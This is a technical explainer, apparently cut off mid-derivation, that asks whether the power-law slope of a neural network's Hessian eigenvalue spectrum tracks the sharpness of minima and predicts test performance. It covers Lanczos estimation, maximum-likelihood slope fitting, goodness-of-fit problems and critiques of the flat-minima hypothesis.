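# Does the slope of the Hessian eigenvalue spectrum track the sharpness of minima and predict test performance?

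## What does the Hessian spectrum say about a trained network?

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it makes few errors on a set of examples. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error with respect to the parameters, and it describes how the error curves around the point where training stopped. Its eigenvalues, listed from largest to smallest, make up the Hessian spectrum. In a trained network, a few eigenvalues are large and nearly all the rest are close to zero. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, reported that the large ones fall off as a power law. They proposed that the steepness of this fall, the spectral slope, indicates how sharply the error curves and predicts how well the network does on new data.

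### Training loss, test performance and the gap

The training loss is an average over the N training examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ; x_j, y_j)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and ℓ measures how far the network's answer to input x_j is from the correct answer y_j. A minimum is a setting of the parameters from which no small step lowers the loss. Training algorithms reduce the loss and usually stop near a minimum, not exactly at one.

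Test performance is accuracy or loss on data that the network did not train on. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and on the test data. A network can have a smaller gap than another but worse test performance. For example, if network A gets 100% of its training examples and 92% of the test examples right, while network B gets 91% and 89%, B has the smaller gap (2 points against 8) but A performs better on the test data.

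The conflict disappears when all the models fit their training data equally well, because the gap and the test error then differ by a constant. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) faulted earlier work for comparing models with very different training errors, and trained all their own networks to the same loss. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) found similar trends whether they compared sharpness with test error or with the gap. That finding is reassuring only for their models. Where training losses differ a lot, a result about the gap may be little help in choosing a model.

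### Eigenvalues, the top eigenvalue and the trace

Move the parameters from θ by a small vector δ. To second order, the loss becomes

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient (the list of first derivatives) and H is the Hessian. At a minimum g is zero, so the whole change comes from the last term. H is symmetric, which guarantees a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, along which H simply multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ. A step of length ρ along an eigenvector changes the loss by ½λρ². If λ is large the loss climbs steeply. If it is zero the loss stays level to this order. A negative λ means that the loss falls, so the point is not a minimum at all.

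The two-parameter loss L(a, b) = 2.5a² + 4ab + 2.5b² has its minimum at a = b = 0. Its Hessian has 5s on the diagonal and 4s elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The eigenvalue is 9 in the direction where a and b increase equally, and 1 in the direction where one increases as much as the other decreases. A step of length 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.045 in the first direction and by 0.005 in the second.

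The top eigenvalue, λ_1, is 9 here. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, 10, and also the sum of the diagonal entries, which makes it easier to compute. Dividing the trace by the number of parameters gives the average curvature over all directions, here 5, so a step of length 0.1 in a random direction raises the loss by ½ × 5 × 0.01 = 0.025 on average.

The top eigenvalue λ_1 and the trace of the Hessian are the two usual measures of sharpness. The largest rise in loss within a small distance ρ of a minimum is (ρ²/2)λ_1. The average rise under random noise of standard deviation ρ on every weight is (ρ²/2) times the trace. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved both statements in a more general form that rescales each weight by its own size. They also noted that the gradient term dominates the worst case away from a minimum, because it grows with ρ rather than ρ². The top eigenvalue is therefore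 a poor guide to the worst nearby loss for a network that stopped well short of a minimum.

The two measures can disagree. A bowl with eigenvalues 6 and 6 has a larger trace than the bowl above (12 against 10) but a smaller top eigenvalue (6 against 9), so it is sharper by trace and flatter by top eigenvalue. This also happens in training, at least in a toy model. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 "diagonal linear networks", in which the weight on each input is a product of two parameters, and found that the rescaled trace and the rescaled top eigenvalue could even move in opposite directions.

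### A few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero

A network with 28 million parameters has a Hessian with nearly 800 trillion entries, so researchers don't write it out. They multiply the Hessian by chosen vectors, which takes only a few gradient computations per vector, and feed the products to the Lanczos algorithm. The algorithm builds a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and give a rough distribution of the rest.

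The Hessian spectrum can be computed exactly for very small networks. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) did this for networks of around 5,000 parameters and found a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers well away from it. When they trained networks to sort points into 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of clusters each time. Adding parameters made the bulk bigger and left the outliers much as they were.

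Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found the same structure in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, trained on several standard datasets. There were again about as many outliers as classes.

The bulk exists partly because one of the Hessian's two terms has few non-zero eigenvalues. That term comes from the first derivatives of the network's outputs, and it can have no more non-zero eigenvalues than there are training examples times outputs. With 50,000 images and ten classes, that is at most 500,000, under 2% of VGG11's 28 million eigenvalues. The other term comes from the outputs' second derivatives. Sagun and colleagues argued that one can ignore it late in training, but Papyan measured both terms and found that the second was never negligible. Most of the bulk came from the second term, while the outliers came from the first. The near-zero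 eigenvalues are therefore small but not all exactly zero.

Redundancy among the weights also produces flat directions. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and is trained to return 1 for the input 1. The loss ½(uv − 1)² is zero whenever uv = 1. At u = v = 1 the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount.

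Negative eigenvalues and estimation error complicate any measure built on the spectrum. Papyan still found negative eigenvalues after hundreds of passes through the data, though in Sagun and colleagues' networks they were much smaller in magnitude than the outliers. Estimates of the bulk are imprecise enough that *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) counts an eigenvalue as negative only if its magnitude exceeds 0.1% of the largest eigenvalue.

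In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters on a sample of Wikipedia text. They found very large negative eigenvalues, so the model was not at a minimum on that text. They ran only ten Lanczos steps and did not know what data the model had trained on, and they call the plot indicative. In a much smaller language model, Pythia-160M, they found isolated outliers on text from its own training set. The outliers showed clearly only when the step size of their numerical derivative was between 0.0001 and 0.001. With a step well outside that range, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

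### The flat-minima hypothesis

The idea that curvature is related to test performance predates these measurements. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and argued that networks in such regions overfit less.

They argued that weights at a sharp minimum need many digits, because a small rounding error raises the loss a lot, while coarse values are enough at a flat one. In the bowl with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the shallow direction tolerates an error three times as large as the steep one for the same rise in loss, which saves about 1.6 bits. A network that takes fewer bits to write down is simpler under the minimum description length principle, according to which the shorter of two adequate descriptions should generalise better.

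"Flat Minima" (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) presents an algorithm that looks for weights with low error, surrounded by a large box in weight space where the network's outputs hardly change. In one test, networks were trained on 200 points from a noisy two-class problem whose lowest possible error was 9.27%. Ten networks trained the ordinary way finished 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten trained with the new algorithm from the same starting weights finished 0 to 0.25 points above it. The gain is consistent, but the networks were small, with 20 hidden units, and the box volume depends on every weight, so it is a different measure from the top eigenvalue or the trace.

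Later work relies more on a picture in which the loss on new data is a slightly shifted or perturbed version of the training loss. The shift raises the loss less for a network at the bottom of a wide valley than for one in a narrow ravine. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) states the resulting prediction that sharpness should correlate with the generalisation gap. This prediction extends to test performance only when the models being compared fit their training data about equally well.

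The two-weight network illustrates the best-known objection, which Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017. If u = 10 and v = 0.1, the product is still 1, so the network computes exactly the same function and its test performance is unchanged. The top eigenvalue, however, has gone from 2 to about 100. A change of weights that leaves the function the same is called a reparameterisation, and it can change both the top eigenvalue and the trace. The hypothesis may still hold for networks that ordinary training produces, since training may never reach such lopsided weights, but a raw sharpness value has no fixed meaning outside the set of models being compared. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports artificial tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

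### Rank correlation

Researchers usually test these ideas by training a collection of networks and checking whether a measure ranks them in the same order as their test results. Here are five invented models.

| Model | Top eigenvalue | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5.0 |
| B | 20 | 5.4 |
| C | 30 | 5.2 |
| D | 40 | 6.1 |
| E | 50 | 5.9 |

Kendall's coefficient, written τ, is computed from every pair of models. A pair scores +1 if the sharper model also has the higher error and −1 if it has the lower, and τ is the average score. Eight of the ten pairs here score +1 and two (B with C, D with E) score −1, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The coefficient ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's coefficient, which correlates the positions in the two rankings, is 0.8 for the same models, so Kendall and Spearman values are not directly comparable. Both coefficients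 would be negative if the models were ranked by test accuracy instead of test error.

Five more models, trained with stronger data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images), might have top eigenvalues of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 and test errors of 4.0, 4.4, 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6. Within this new group τ is again 0.6. But every new model is sharper than every old one and has a lower error, so sharpness and error rank all 25 mixed pairs in opposite orders, and τ over the ten models is about −0.29. Sharper models therefore tend to have higher error within each group but lower error across all ten. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNet-18 image classifiers. The correlation was strong among networks with the same augmentation settings, but over all the networks the coefficient was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they first normalised the networks' outputs.

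Mixing models trained with different settings can also make a measure look more predictive than it is. Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that registers only a network's depth and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. It scored 0.362 over all their models, but 0.11 when they compared only models that differed in a single training setting and averaged the results. A more serious problem is that a setting such as the learning rate may change both the measure and the test result without either affecting the other. A correlation found in one set of runs can therefore weaken or reverse with a different mix of optimisers, learning rates or datasets.

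### The links in the claim

The proposal about the spectral slope combines three correlations. The first is between slope and sharpness. Xie and colleagues report that a smaller slope goes with a smaller top eigenvalue and trace. The second, between sharpness and test performance, is the modern form of the flat-minima hypothesis. The third links slope directly to test performance and needs separate evidence.

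Slope can correlate with sharpness, and sharpness with test error, without slope correlating with test error. A Kendall coefficient of 0.5 means that two orderings disagree on a quarter of the pairs. If slope and sharpness disagree on one quarter, and sharpness and test error on a different quarter, then slope and test error disagree on half, and their coefficient is zero. Slope could also, in principle, predict test performance among networks whose sharpness does not, because multiplying every eigenvalue by ten makes a minimum ten times sharper by either measure but does not change the slope.

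## What is the spectral slope and how is it measured?

The spectral slope measures how fast the large Hessian eigenvalues shrink from one to the next. Xie and colleagues plotted the 6,000 largest eigenvalues of a trained LeNet, a small image classifier, against their rank (1 for the largest, 2 for the next, and so on) on logarithmic axes. The points fell close to a straight line, except for about ten of the largest. The eigenvalues of an untrained LeNet did not follow a straight line.

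### The power law

A straight line on such a plot corresponds to the law

λ_k = λ_1 k^(−s)

because taking logarithms gives ln λ_k = ln λ_1 − s ln k, a line that falls with slope s. If s = 1, the second eigenvalue is half the first and the thousandth is a thousandth of it. If s = 1.2, the thousandth is about a four-thousandth of the first.

The same law can be written in terms of the density of eigenvalues, meaning how closely they are packed around each value. If the density is proportional to λ^(−β), the number of eigenvalues above a given λ is proportional to λ^(−(β−1)). Since k eigenvalues are at least as large as λ_k, the rank k is proportional to λ_k^(−(β−1)), and solving for λ_k gives s = 1/(β − 1). A larger β therefore gives a smaller s. For example, s is 1.25 when β = 1.8, 1 when β = 2, and 0.83 when β = 2.2.

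The law also determines the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. With s = 1, the gap below rank k is λ_1/(k(k+1)), which is about 1% of λ_1 at rank 10 and about a millionth at rank 1,000. In general, the gaps should fall off with an exponent close to s + 1. For LeNets trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), the predicted exponents are 2.01 and 2.07. Xie and colleagues estimated 1.82 and 1.92, so the predictions are roughly right but somewhat high.

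### Getting the eigenvalues

The simplest method is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian and rescales it to length 1 until the direction with the largest eigenvalue (in magnitude) dominates. Removing that direction and starting again gives the next eigenvalue. Each multiplication divides the error by the ratio of the current eigenvalue to the next. In the bowl with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the error shrinks ninefold per step, but at rank 1,000 of a spectrum with s = 1 it shrinks by only 0.1%.

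The Lanczos algorithm makes better use of the same multiplications. At each step it multiplies the current vector by the Hessian, subtracts the parts that lie along the current and previous vectors, and rescales the remainder to get the next vector. The numbers from these subtractions and rescalings form a small matrix, nonzero only on and next to the diagonal, whose eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian. *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists the procedure line by line.

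Running m steps yields m numbers, some of which approximate the spectrum beyond the m largest eigenvalues, as *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) points out. Only the first few are accurate, far fewer than m, so getting 1,000 reliable eigenvalues takes well over 1,000 steps.

The Lanczos vectors are perpendicular in exact arithmetic, but on a computer rounding errors make them drift. Papyan found that this drift produced "ghost" eigenvalues, which are repeated copies of real ones. The ghosts did little harm to his density plots, but in a ranked list each one pushes all the smaller eigenvalues down a place. Correcting the drift at each step prevents ghosts but requires keeping every earlier vector in memory, and each vector has one entry per parameter. Storing 1,000 vectors takes about a quarter of a gigabyte for a LeNet with 62,000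 parameters and about 45 gigabytes for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million. Xie and colleagues cited GPU memory as the reason they showed only the top 50 eigenvalues of ResNet-18. By the time of *HessFormer* (2025), spectrum estimates had reached networks of about seven billion parameters.

Xie and colleagues also computed a spectrum by power iteration, and it closely matched the Lanczos result, so the straight line is unlikely to be an artefact of the algorithm.

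Comparing the slope with sharpness also requires the trace, which is usually computed with Hutchinson's estimator. This method draws a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 and computes vᵀHv. The off-diagonal terms average to zero over many draws, so the average of vᵀHv approaches the trace. For example, the two-parameter bowl has a Hessian with 5s on the diagonal and 4s elsewhere, so v = (1, 1) gives 18 and v = (1, −1) gives 2. These average to 10, the trace. The method doesn't give individual eigenvalues, so it can't measure the slope.

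### From eigenvalues to ŝ

Few real quantities follow a power law down to their smallest values, so anyone fitting one has to choose a cutoff. Xie and colleagues used the top K eigenvalues, with K = 1,000 for LeNet and 50 for ResNet-18, and set the cutoff at the smallest of them, λ_K. They argued that the large eigenvalues matter most for sharpness and that estimates of the near-zero ones take a lot of computation and are very inaccurate.

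They then estimated β by maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. Above the cutoff, the density of a power law is (β − 1)/λ_K × (λ/λ_K)^(−β). Multiplying this over the K eigenvalues, taking the logarithm and setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

K/(β − 1) = Σ ln(λ_i/λ_K)

and so β̂ = 1 + K / Σ ln(λ_i/λ_K). Since s = 1/(β − 1), the slope is

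ŝ = (1/K) Σ ln(λ_i/λ_K)

The spectral slope is therefore the average, over the top K eigenvalues, of the logarithm of each eigenvalue's ratio to the K-th, so it can be computed without fitting a line.

This form shows that ŝ is most sensitive to λ_K, the eigenvalue that Lanczos is likely to estimate least accurately. Because λ_K appears in every term, underestimating it by 10% raises ŝ by about 0.1 at both K = 50 and K = 1,000 if the larger eigenvalues are right. Doubling λ_1 alone raises ŝ by ln 2/K, which is 0.014 at K = 50 and 0.0007 at K = 1,000.

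The standard error of β̂ is (β̂ − 1)/√K, so the standard error of the slope is about ŝ/√K. This gives 0.03 for LeNet on MNIST, with ŝ = 1.009 and K = 1,000, and 0.12 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with ŝ = 0.873 and K = 50. The error of a difference between two networks is √2 times larger, so the slopes of two LeNets must differ by about 0.09, and those of two ResNet-18s by about 0.35, for the gap to exceed two standard errors. The errors in Xie and colleagues' tables match this formula, so they leave out any variation between training runs with different random seeds.

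Slopes measured with different K are also hard to compare. If the eigenvalues follow λ_k = λ_1/k exactly, with a true slope of 1, the formula returns 0.996 at K = 1,000 but 0.94 at K = 50. More seriously, the two cutoffs may cover different parts of the spectrum. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, traced the layout of the spectrum to the classes in the data. With C classes, he found one isolated top eigenvalue, then C − 1 outliers, then a "mini-bulk" of about C(C − 1) eigenvalues, and finally the main bulk. Each feature disappeared when he removed the matching component of the matrix.

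For ten classes, these groups make up 1 + 9 + 90 = 100 eigenvalues. The first ten are presumably those that Xie and colleagues saw deviate from the line. If the same layout holds in their networks, a fit with K = 1,000 describes mostly the upper part of the main bulk, while a fit with K = 50 describes only eigenvalues that come from the class structure. The ResNet-18 and LeNet slopes would then measure different things.

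### Does a power law fit?

The formula returns a slope for any list of positive numbers, whether or not they follow a power law. Xie and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test's distance, d, is the largest difference, across all values, between the fraction of eigenvalues below a value and the fraction the fitted law predicts. The test rejects the power law at the 5% level if d exceeds 1.36/√K, which is 0.043 for K = 1,000 eigenvalues and 0.192 for K = 50.

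The paper's main text and appendix both state this rule backwards, saying that a distance above the critical value supports the power law. Its tables apply the rule correctly, so a trained LeNet on MNIST passes with d = 0.009 and an untrained one fails with d = 0.080. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) states the rule correctly. The ResNet-18 table also uses a critical value of 0.176 where the formula gives 0.192, but this changes none of the test results.

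The critical value itself has a bigger problem. The 1.36 applies to a distribution fixed in advance, but here the exponent is fitted to the same eigenvalues being tested. Fitting makes the distances smaller, so the test is too lenient. The logarithms of power-law draws follow an exponential distribution, for which statisticians have worked out the corrected threshold. It is roughly 0.035 at K = 1,000 and 0.15 at K = 50. The main LeNet results still pass, but a few others no longer do, including ResNet-18 trained with the RAdam optimiser (d = 0.168) and LeNet trained on CIFAR-100 with plain stochastic gradient descent (d = 0.038).

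Both thresholds also assume that the eigenvalues are independent draws, but they are not independent because they all come from one matrix. Neighbouring eigenvalues of random matrices tend not to lie very close together, so they are spaced more evenly than independent draws. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* describes an indirect test for this kind of spacing in network Hessians.

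The LeNet results suggest that independence fails. A thousand independent draws from an exact power law would typically give a distance of about 0.02 after fitting, but most of the MNIST LeNets have distances near 0.01. This unusually close fit supports the straight line as a description, but it also means that the 5% level and the standard error of ŝ have no clear meaning here.

The usual guide to this kind of fitting is *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), from which Xie and colleagues took their estimator. It recommends choosing the cutoff that minimizes the distance between the data and the fitted law, instead of fixing the cutoff beforehand. Its test of the fit generates many artificial datasets from the fitted law, refits each one, and counts how often their distances exceed the real data's. This bootstrap accounts for the exponent having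 been estimated from the same data, but it would not correct for dependence among the eigenvalues, because the artificial datasets consist of independent draws.

Clauset and colleagues also insist on comparing the power law with other distributions, since several of them look almost straight over a limited range. At K = 1,000 and a slope near 1, the fitted eigenvalues span a factor of about 1,000. At K = 50, the ResNet-18 eigenvalues span a factor of only about 30, and a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithms follow a bell curve) could look straight over that range. Clauset and colleagues' rule of thumb is to use at least 50 points, and the ResNet-18 fits have exactly 50. Xie and colleagues reported no comparison with another distribution. Passing their test shows that the large eigenvalues lie near a straight line, but not whether a power law describes them better than a gently curved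 alternative.

### Was the observation new?

Xie and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to find a power law in the Hessian spectrum. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) repeated the claim in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* and extended it to language models.

In 2018, Papyan reported a power-law trend for only the Hessian's second-derivative term, which produces most of the bulk. He computed it on test data for a VGG11 classifier trained on a subset of MNIST. Over part of the range, the eigenvalue density followed |λ|^(−2.7), with an R² of 0.99. A more precise method, which estimated the spectrum of the logarithm directly, gave an exponent of −2.2, also with an R² of 0.99. He noted that the standard random-matrix distributions could not produce such a spectrum.

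By the formula s = 1/(β − 1), those two exponents correspond to slopes of about 0.6 and 0.8, a large difference for one spectrum, and neither R² value reflects it. Xie and colleagues seem to have been the first to fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues of the whole Hessian and to propose that the slope is meaningful. But a power law had already been reported in part of the Hessian, and their paper cites later work by Papyan without mentioning this earlier result.

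### The maximum-entropy explanation

Xie and colleagues also offered an explanation for the law, based on the principle of maximum entropy. Under this principle, the best guess for an unknown distribution is the most spread-out one that fits what is known about it. Their derivation applies the principle to p(λ), the density of the eigenvalues.

1. The entropy of the spectrum is S_p = −∫ p ln p dλ, which is larger the more evenly the eigenvalues spread out.
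2. A flat minimum occupies a larger volume of parameter space, and the volume grows with det(H⁻¹), the inverse of the product of the eigenvalues. They treat its logarithm as a second entropy, S_vol.
3. They maximise S_p + β_vol S_vol, where β_vol is a weight on volume, subject to the condition that p integrates to 1.
4. The solution is a power of λ.

The sign of the volume term is wrong in the paper. The logarithm of det(H⁻¹) is minus the sum of the ln λ_i, so S_vol should be proportional to −∫ p ln λ dλ, but the paper prints it without the minus. With the sign corrected, setting the derivative to zero gives

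−ln p − β_vol ln λ − constant = 0

and therefore p ∝ λ^(−β_vol), so the density exponent β equals the weight on volume. The paper prints this same condition, then writes the solution as λ^(+β_vol) and sets β = −β_vol to recover a falling curve. Taken literally, that would make the weight on volume about −2, as if training preferred small, sharp minima. The corrected weight is about +2, which suits the authors' own story much better. The power-law form comes out the same either way.

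With the sign corrected, the argument also implies that a stronger preference for volume means a smaller slope, since s = 1/(β_vol − 1). This agrees with the claim that flatter minima have smaller slopes.

The maximum-entropy derivation does not predict the size of the slope. Xie and colleagues found slopes close to 1, which require β_vol close to 2, but nothing in the derivation sets β_vol. For a power law above a cutoff λ_K, the average of ln(λ/λ_K) is exactly the slope s, so maximising entropy with the average log eigenvalue fixed gives a power law whose slope equals the chosen average. Xie and colleagues also reported slopes averaging 1.045 in the vibrations of 9,166 proteins and conjectured a common mechanism, but they did not derive the protein slope either.

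The derivation has other gaps. Logarithms are defined only for positive eigenvalues, but trained networks have many eigenvalues near zero and some negative ones. A density of λ^(−2) also integrates to infinity near λ = 0, so the law needs a cutoff that the derivation does not provide. The derivation does not involve test data, so any connection between the slope and test performance has to come from the assumption that high-volume minima generalise well, which is the flat-minima hypothesis.

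The argument also assumes that training has reached something like equilibrium, which is how Xie and colleagues explain why untrained networks lack a power law. They acknowledged that researchers dispute this assumption. In a paper on stochastic gradients, four of the five authors then found that the covariance of gradients computed on small batches of data followed a power law in untrained networks as well as trained ones. The argument does not cover this result, and they listed the lack of a theoretical explanation for it among the paper's main limitations.

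### Other exponents with similar names

Researchers fit power laws to several other matrices in neural networks, and the exponents are easy to mix up.

| Exponent | Matrix | Fitted to | When the eigenvalues fall faster with rank, it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ŝ | Hessian | eigenvalue against rank | larger |
| β | Hessian | density of eigenvalues | smaller |
| α | weight matrix of one layer (W), as WᵀW | density of eigenvalues | smaller |
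| αReQ | covariance of activations | eigenvalue against rank | larger |

The weight exponent α comes from a theory by Martin and Mahoney, who proposed judging how well a network has trained from its weights alone, without any data. They put α between 2 and 6 for well-trained layers, which would correspond to slopes from 1 down to 0.2 in the rank form. Unlike α, the Hessian slope depends on the data and the loss, so it can change when the same weights are evaluated on different data.

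In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues ran 15,000 texts through language models and recorded the activations, the values a network computes while processing an input, for the last word-piece of each text. They then fitted the exponent αReQ to the covariance of these activations. After an initial warm-up, the exponent fell and then rose during training, while the training loss fell almost steadily. αReQ describes how many directions a model uses to represent text, not how the loss changes when the weights move.

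The gradient covariance is more closely related to the Hessian, but its slope is not a safe substitute for the Hessian's. Many researchers have assumed that the two matrices are proportional near a minimum, yet Xie and colleagues found that their largest eigenvalues sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. For a LeNet trained on MNIST, they reported a covariance slope of 1.30, against 1.01 for the Hessian in the earlier paper.

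Comparisons of the power law with alternatives have used weight matrices. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, trained 100 small fully connected networks on MNIST and pooled each layer's eigenvalues across the networks, giving 51,200 values for most layers. They then ran likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how probable the data are under two distributions. In all six layers, a log-normal, a stretched exponential and a power law with a truncated tail each fitted significantly better than a plain power law. The plain power law fitted better than a simple exponential in five of the six layers.

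For larger pre-trained models, the tests were inconclusive in 325 of the 345 layers examined across two image classifiers and three language models. In the other 20, the log-normal fitted significantly better than the power law. The difference between small and large models may come partly from sample size. With 51,200 pooled values, even a slight bend in the curve becomes statistically significant, while a single layer of a large model has far fewer eigenvalues in its tail. The truncated power law can never fit worse than the plain one, because it has an extra parameter and includes the plain one as a special case.

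These results concern weights and do not carry over to the Hessian, but they show that a spectrum can look like a power law even when another distribution fits it better. Mason-Williams and colleagues ran the comparisons with the same software package that Xie and colleagues recommend for estimating the exponent. Repeating them on the top 1,000 Hessian eigenvalues of a LeNet would therefore take little extra work. The p-values would again depend on the assumption of independent draws, but the likelihoods would at least show whether a curved alternative fits better.

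## Does a steeper spectrum have to mean a sharper minimum?

No, a steeper spectrum can belong to a flatter minimum. The slope depends only on ratios between eigenvalues, while sharpness measures such as the top eigenvalue and the trace depend on how large the eigenvalues are. Two minima can therefore have the same slope and very different sharpness. Slope and sharpness may still rise together in a particular set of trained networks, but the power law alone does not guarantee it.

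### Multiplying the loss by a constant

Multiplying the loss L(θ) by a positive constant c multiplies every second derivative by c, so it also multiplies the trace and every eigenvalue λ_i, including the largest, by c. The slope ŝ stays the same because it depends only on the ratios λ_i/λ_K, in which c cancels.

For example, someone could sum the loss over MNIST's 60,000 training images instead of averaging it. Gradient descent with a learning rate 60,000 times smaller would take the same steps and reach the same network. By either measure the minimum would be 60,000 times sharper, but the spectrum's slope and the test accuracy would be the same.

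Rescaling the weights can have the same effect. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), an image classifier had a top eigenvalue of 1,990. Scaling the model up reduced this to 505 and scaling it down raised it to 7,936, without affecting how well the classifier resisted deliberately altered inputs. Both changes are close to the factor of four expected from doubling or halving all the weights if the loss does not depend on their overall scale. Differentiating L(cθ) = L(θ) twice gives c²H(cθ) = H(θ), so doubling the weights divides every eigenvalue by four and leaves the slope unchanged. Rescaling a single layer changes some eigenvalues more than others, so it can change the slope.

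Noise during training can also change the size of the Hessian eigenvalues without changing the shape of their spectrum. Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023), in *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, trained a network of 883 weights to sort 300 random points into three randomly assigned classes. They then moved the weights downhill while adding random noise of a set strength, the "temperature", and computed the Hessian at 1,000 points along the way. The eigenvalues grew in proportion to the temperature. Dividing the eigenvalues by the temperature put their distributions on one curve, so the slope should be about the same at every temperature.

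Their explanation starts from the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. For a point the network already classifies correctly, this loss is roughly Be^(aθ) along the one direction in weight space that matters. Its second derivative is a²Be^(aθ), which is a² times the loss, so curvature rises and falls with the loss. The labels were random, so the experiment has no bearing on test performance.

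*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary training with cross-entropy. As the weights grow to push the loss towards zero, the top eigenvalue and the trace should shrink. Training for longer can therefore make a minimum flatter by both measures. The slope may also change in this case, because growing weights reduce the loss more on confidently classified examples than on borderline ones.

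In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in language models with 150 million parameters, trained with batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024. They ran 1,200 Lanczos steps per spectrum, enough to resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. Far down the spectrum, the eigenvalues followed the same power law at every batch size, apart from a constant factor. The match was clearest between ranks 100,000 and 10 million, in the Hessian term that comes from the first derivatives of the network's outputs. A slope measured there could not rank these networks by sharpness, because it is the same for all of them.

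One can therefore explain the slope without explaining sharpness. Calvo (2026), in *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, studied the curvature h_k of single layers along the main directions of the gradient. If h_k = cσ_k^α, where σ_k is the gradient's strength in direction k, and σ_k falls as k^(−γ), then h_k falls as k^(−s), with slope s = αγ. Calvo measured α and γ separately in 93 layers, and their product matched the measured slope to within about 2% in the typical layer. The constant c sets the size of the curvature but does not appear in the formula for the slope.

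### Two spectra compared

Xie and colleagues reported a slope of 1.009 for a LeNet trained on MNIST with momentum SGD (stochastic gradient descent that also carries over part of its previous step). A LeNet trained with Yogi, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, had a slope of 1.198. The difference is 0.189, about twice the 0.09 needed to exceed two standard errors.

Even if both spectra are exact power laws over 1,000 eigenvalues, their slopes alone do not determine which minimum is sharper. The comparison needs one more number, so the table fixes first the smallest eigenvalue and then the largest.

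| | Momentum SGD (s = 1.009) | Yogi (s = 1.198) |
|---|---|---|
| **Both have λ_1000 = 1** | | |
| Top eigenvalue | 1,064 | 3,926 |
| Sum of the top 1,000 | 7,740 | 17,100 |
| **Both have λ_1 = 1** | | |
| 1,000th eigenvalue | 0.00094 | 0.00025 |
| Sum of the top 1,000 | 7.3 | 4.4 |

If the 1,000th eigenvalues are equal, the Yogi minimum is sharper. Its top eigenvalue is about 3.7 times as large (1000^0.189), and the sum of its eigenvalues is about 2.2 times as large. If the top eigenvalues are equal, the Yogi minimum is flatter, and the sum of its eigenvalues is about 40% smaller.

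The sum over the top 1,000 eigenvalues is only part of the trace. If the same laws continued to all 62,000 eigenvalues of a LeNet, the top 1,000 would make up about 66% of the trace for momentum SGD and 86% for Yogi. With equal 1,000th eigenvalues, the Yogi trace would be 1.7 times the momentum SGD trace, whereas the ratio of the top-1,000 sums is 2.2. Real spectra do not continue this way, so the true trace ratio could differ from both.

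The slope does determine how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions. One measure of this is the participation ratio, (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², which equals n when n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. It is about 33 for the momentum SGD spectrum and 14 for the Yogi spectrum, and multiplying all the eigenvalues by a constant does not change it. *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) defines sharpness as this kind of unevenness, computed one layer at a time. For exact power laws over the same number of eigenvalues, a steeper spectrum is always sharper by this definition. That follows from the definition, however, and gives no information about how far the loss rises when the weights move.

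### When slope and sharpness rise together

Setting k = K in the power law and taking logarithms gives

ln λ_1 = ln λ_K + s ln K

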